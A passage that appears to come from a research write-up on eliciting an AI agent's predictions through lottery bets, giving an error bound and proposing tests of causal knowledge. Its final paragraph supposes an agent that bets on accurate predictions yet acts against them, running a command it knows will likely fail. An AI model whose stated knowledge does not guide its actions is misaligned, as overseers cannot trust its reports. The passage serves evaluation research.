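average squared error ≤ 2r + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and perfect betting, the typical error is at most 0.05. If the agent falls short by an average of just 1 per cent, that limit rises to 0.15. Evaluators could check the estimate by running the command many times in the copy.

Researchers should also include situations that the agent's normal work never produces, since the record of that work can't show what the agent would predict in them. To test for causal knowledge, they could tell the agent that someone has disabled one service by hand, then see whether its bets change only for the services that depend on the disabled one.

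As with the original extraction, an agent could bet badly despite having accurate predictions, or bet well without using the same predictions when it works. Evaluators could check whether it uses them by giving it new information that makes a command much less likely to succeed, then letting it work without offering bets. If the information would have changed its bets but it runs the command anyway, its knowledge isn't guiding its actions.
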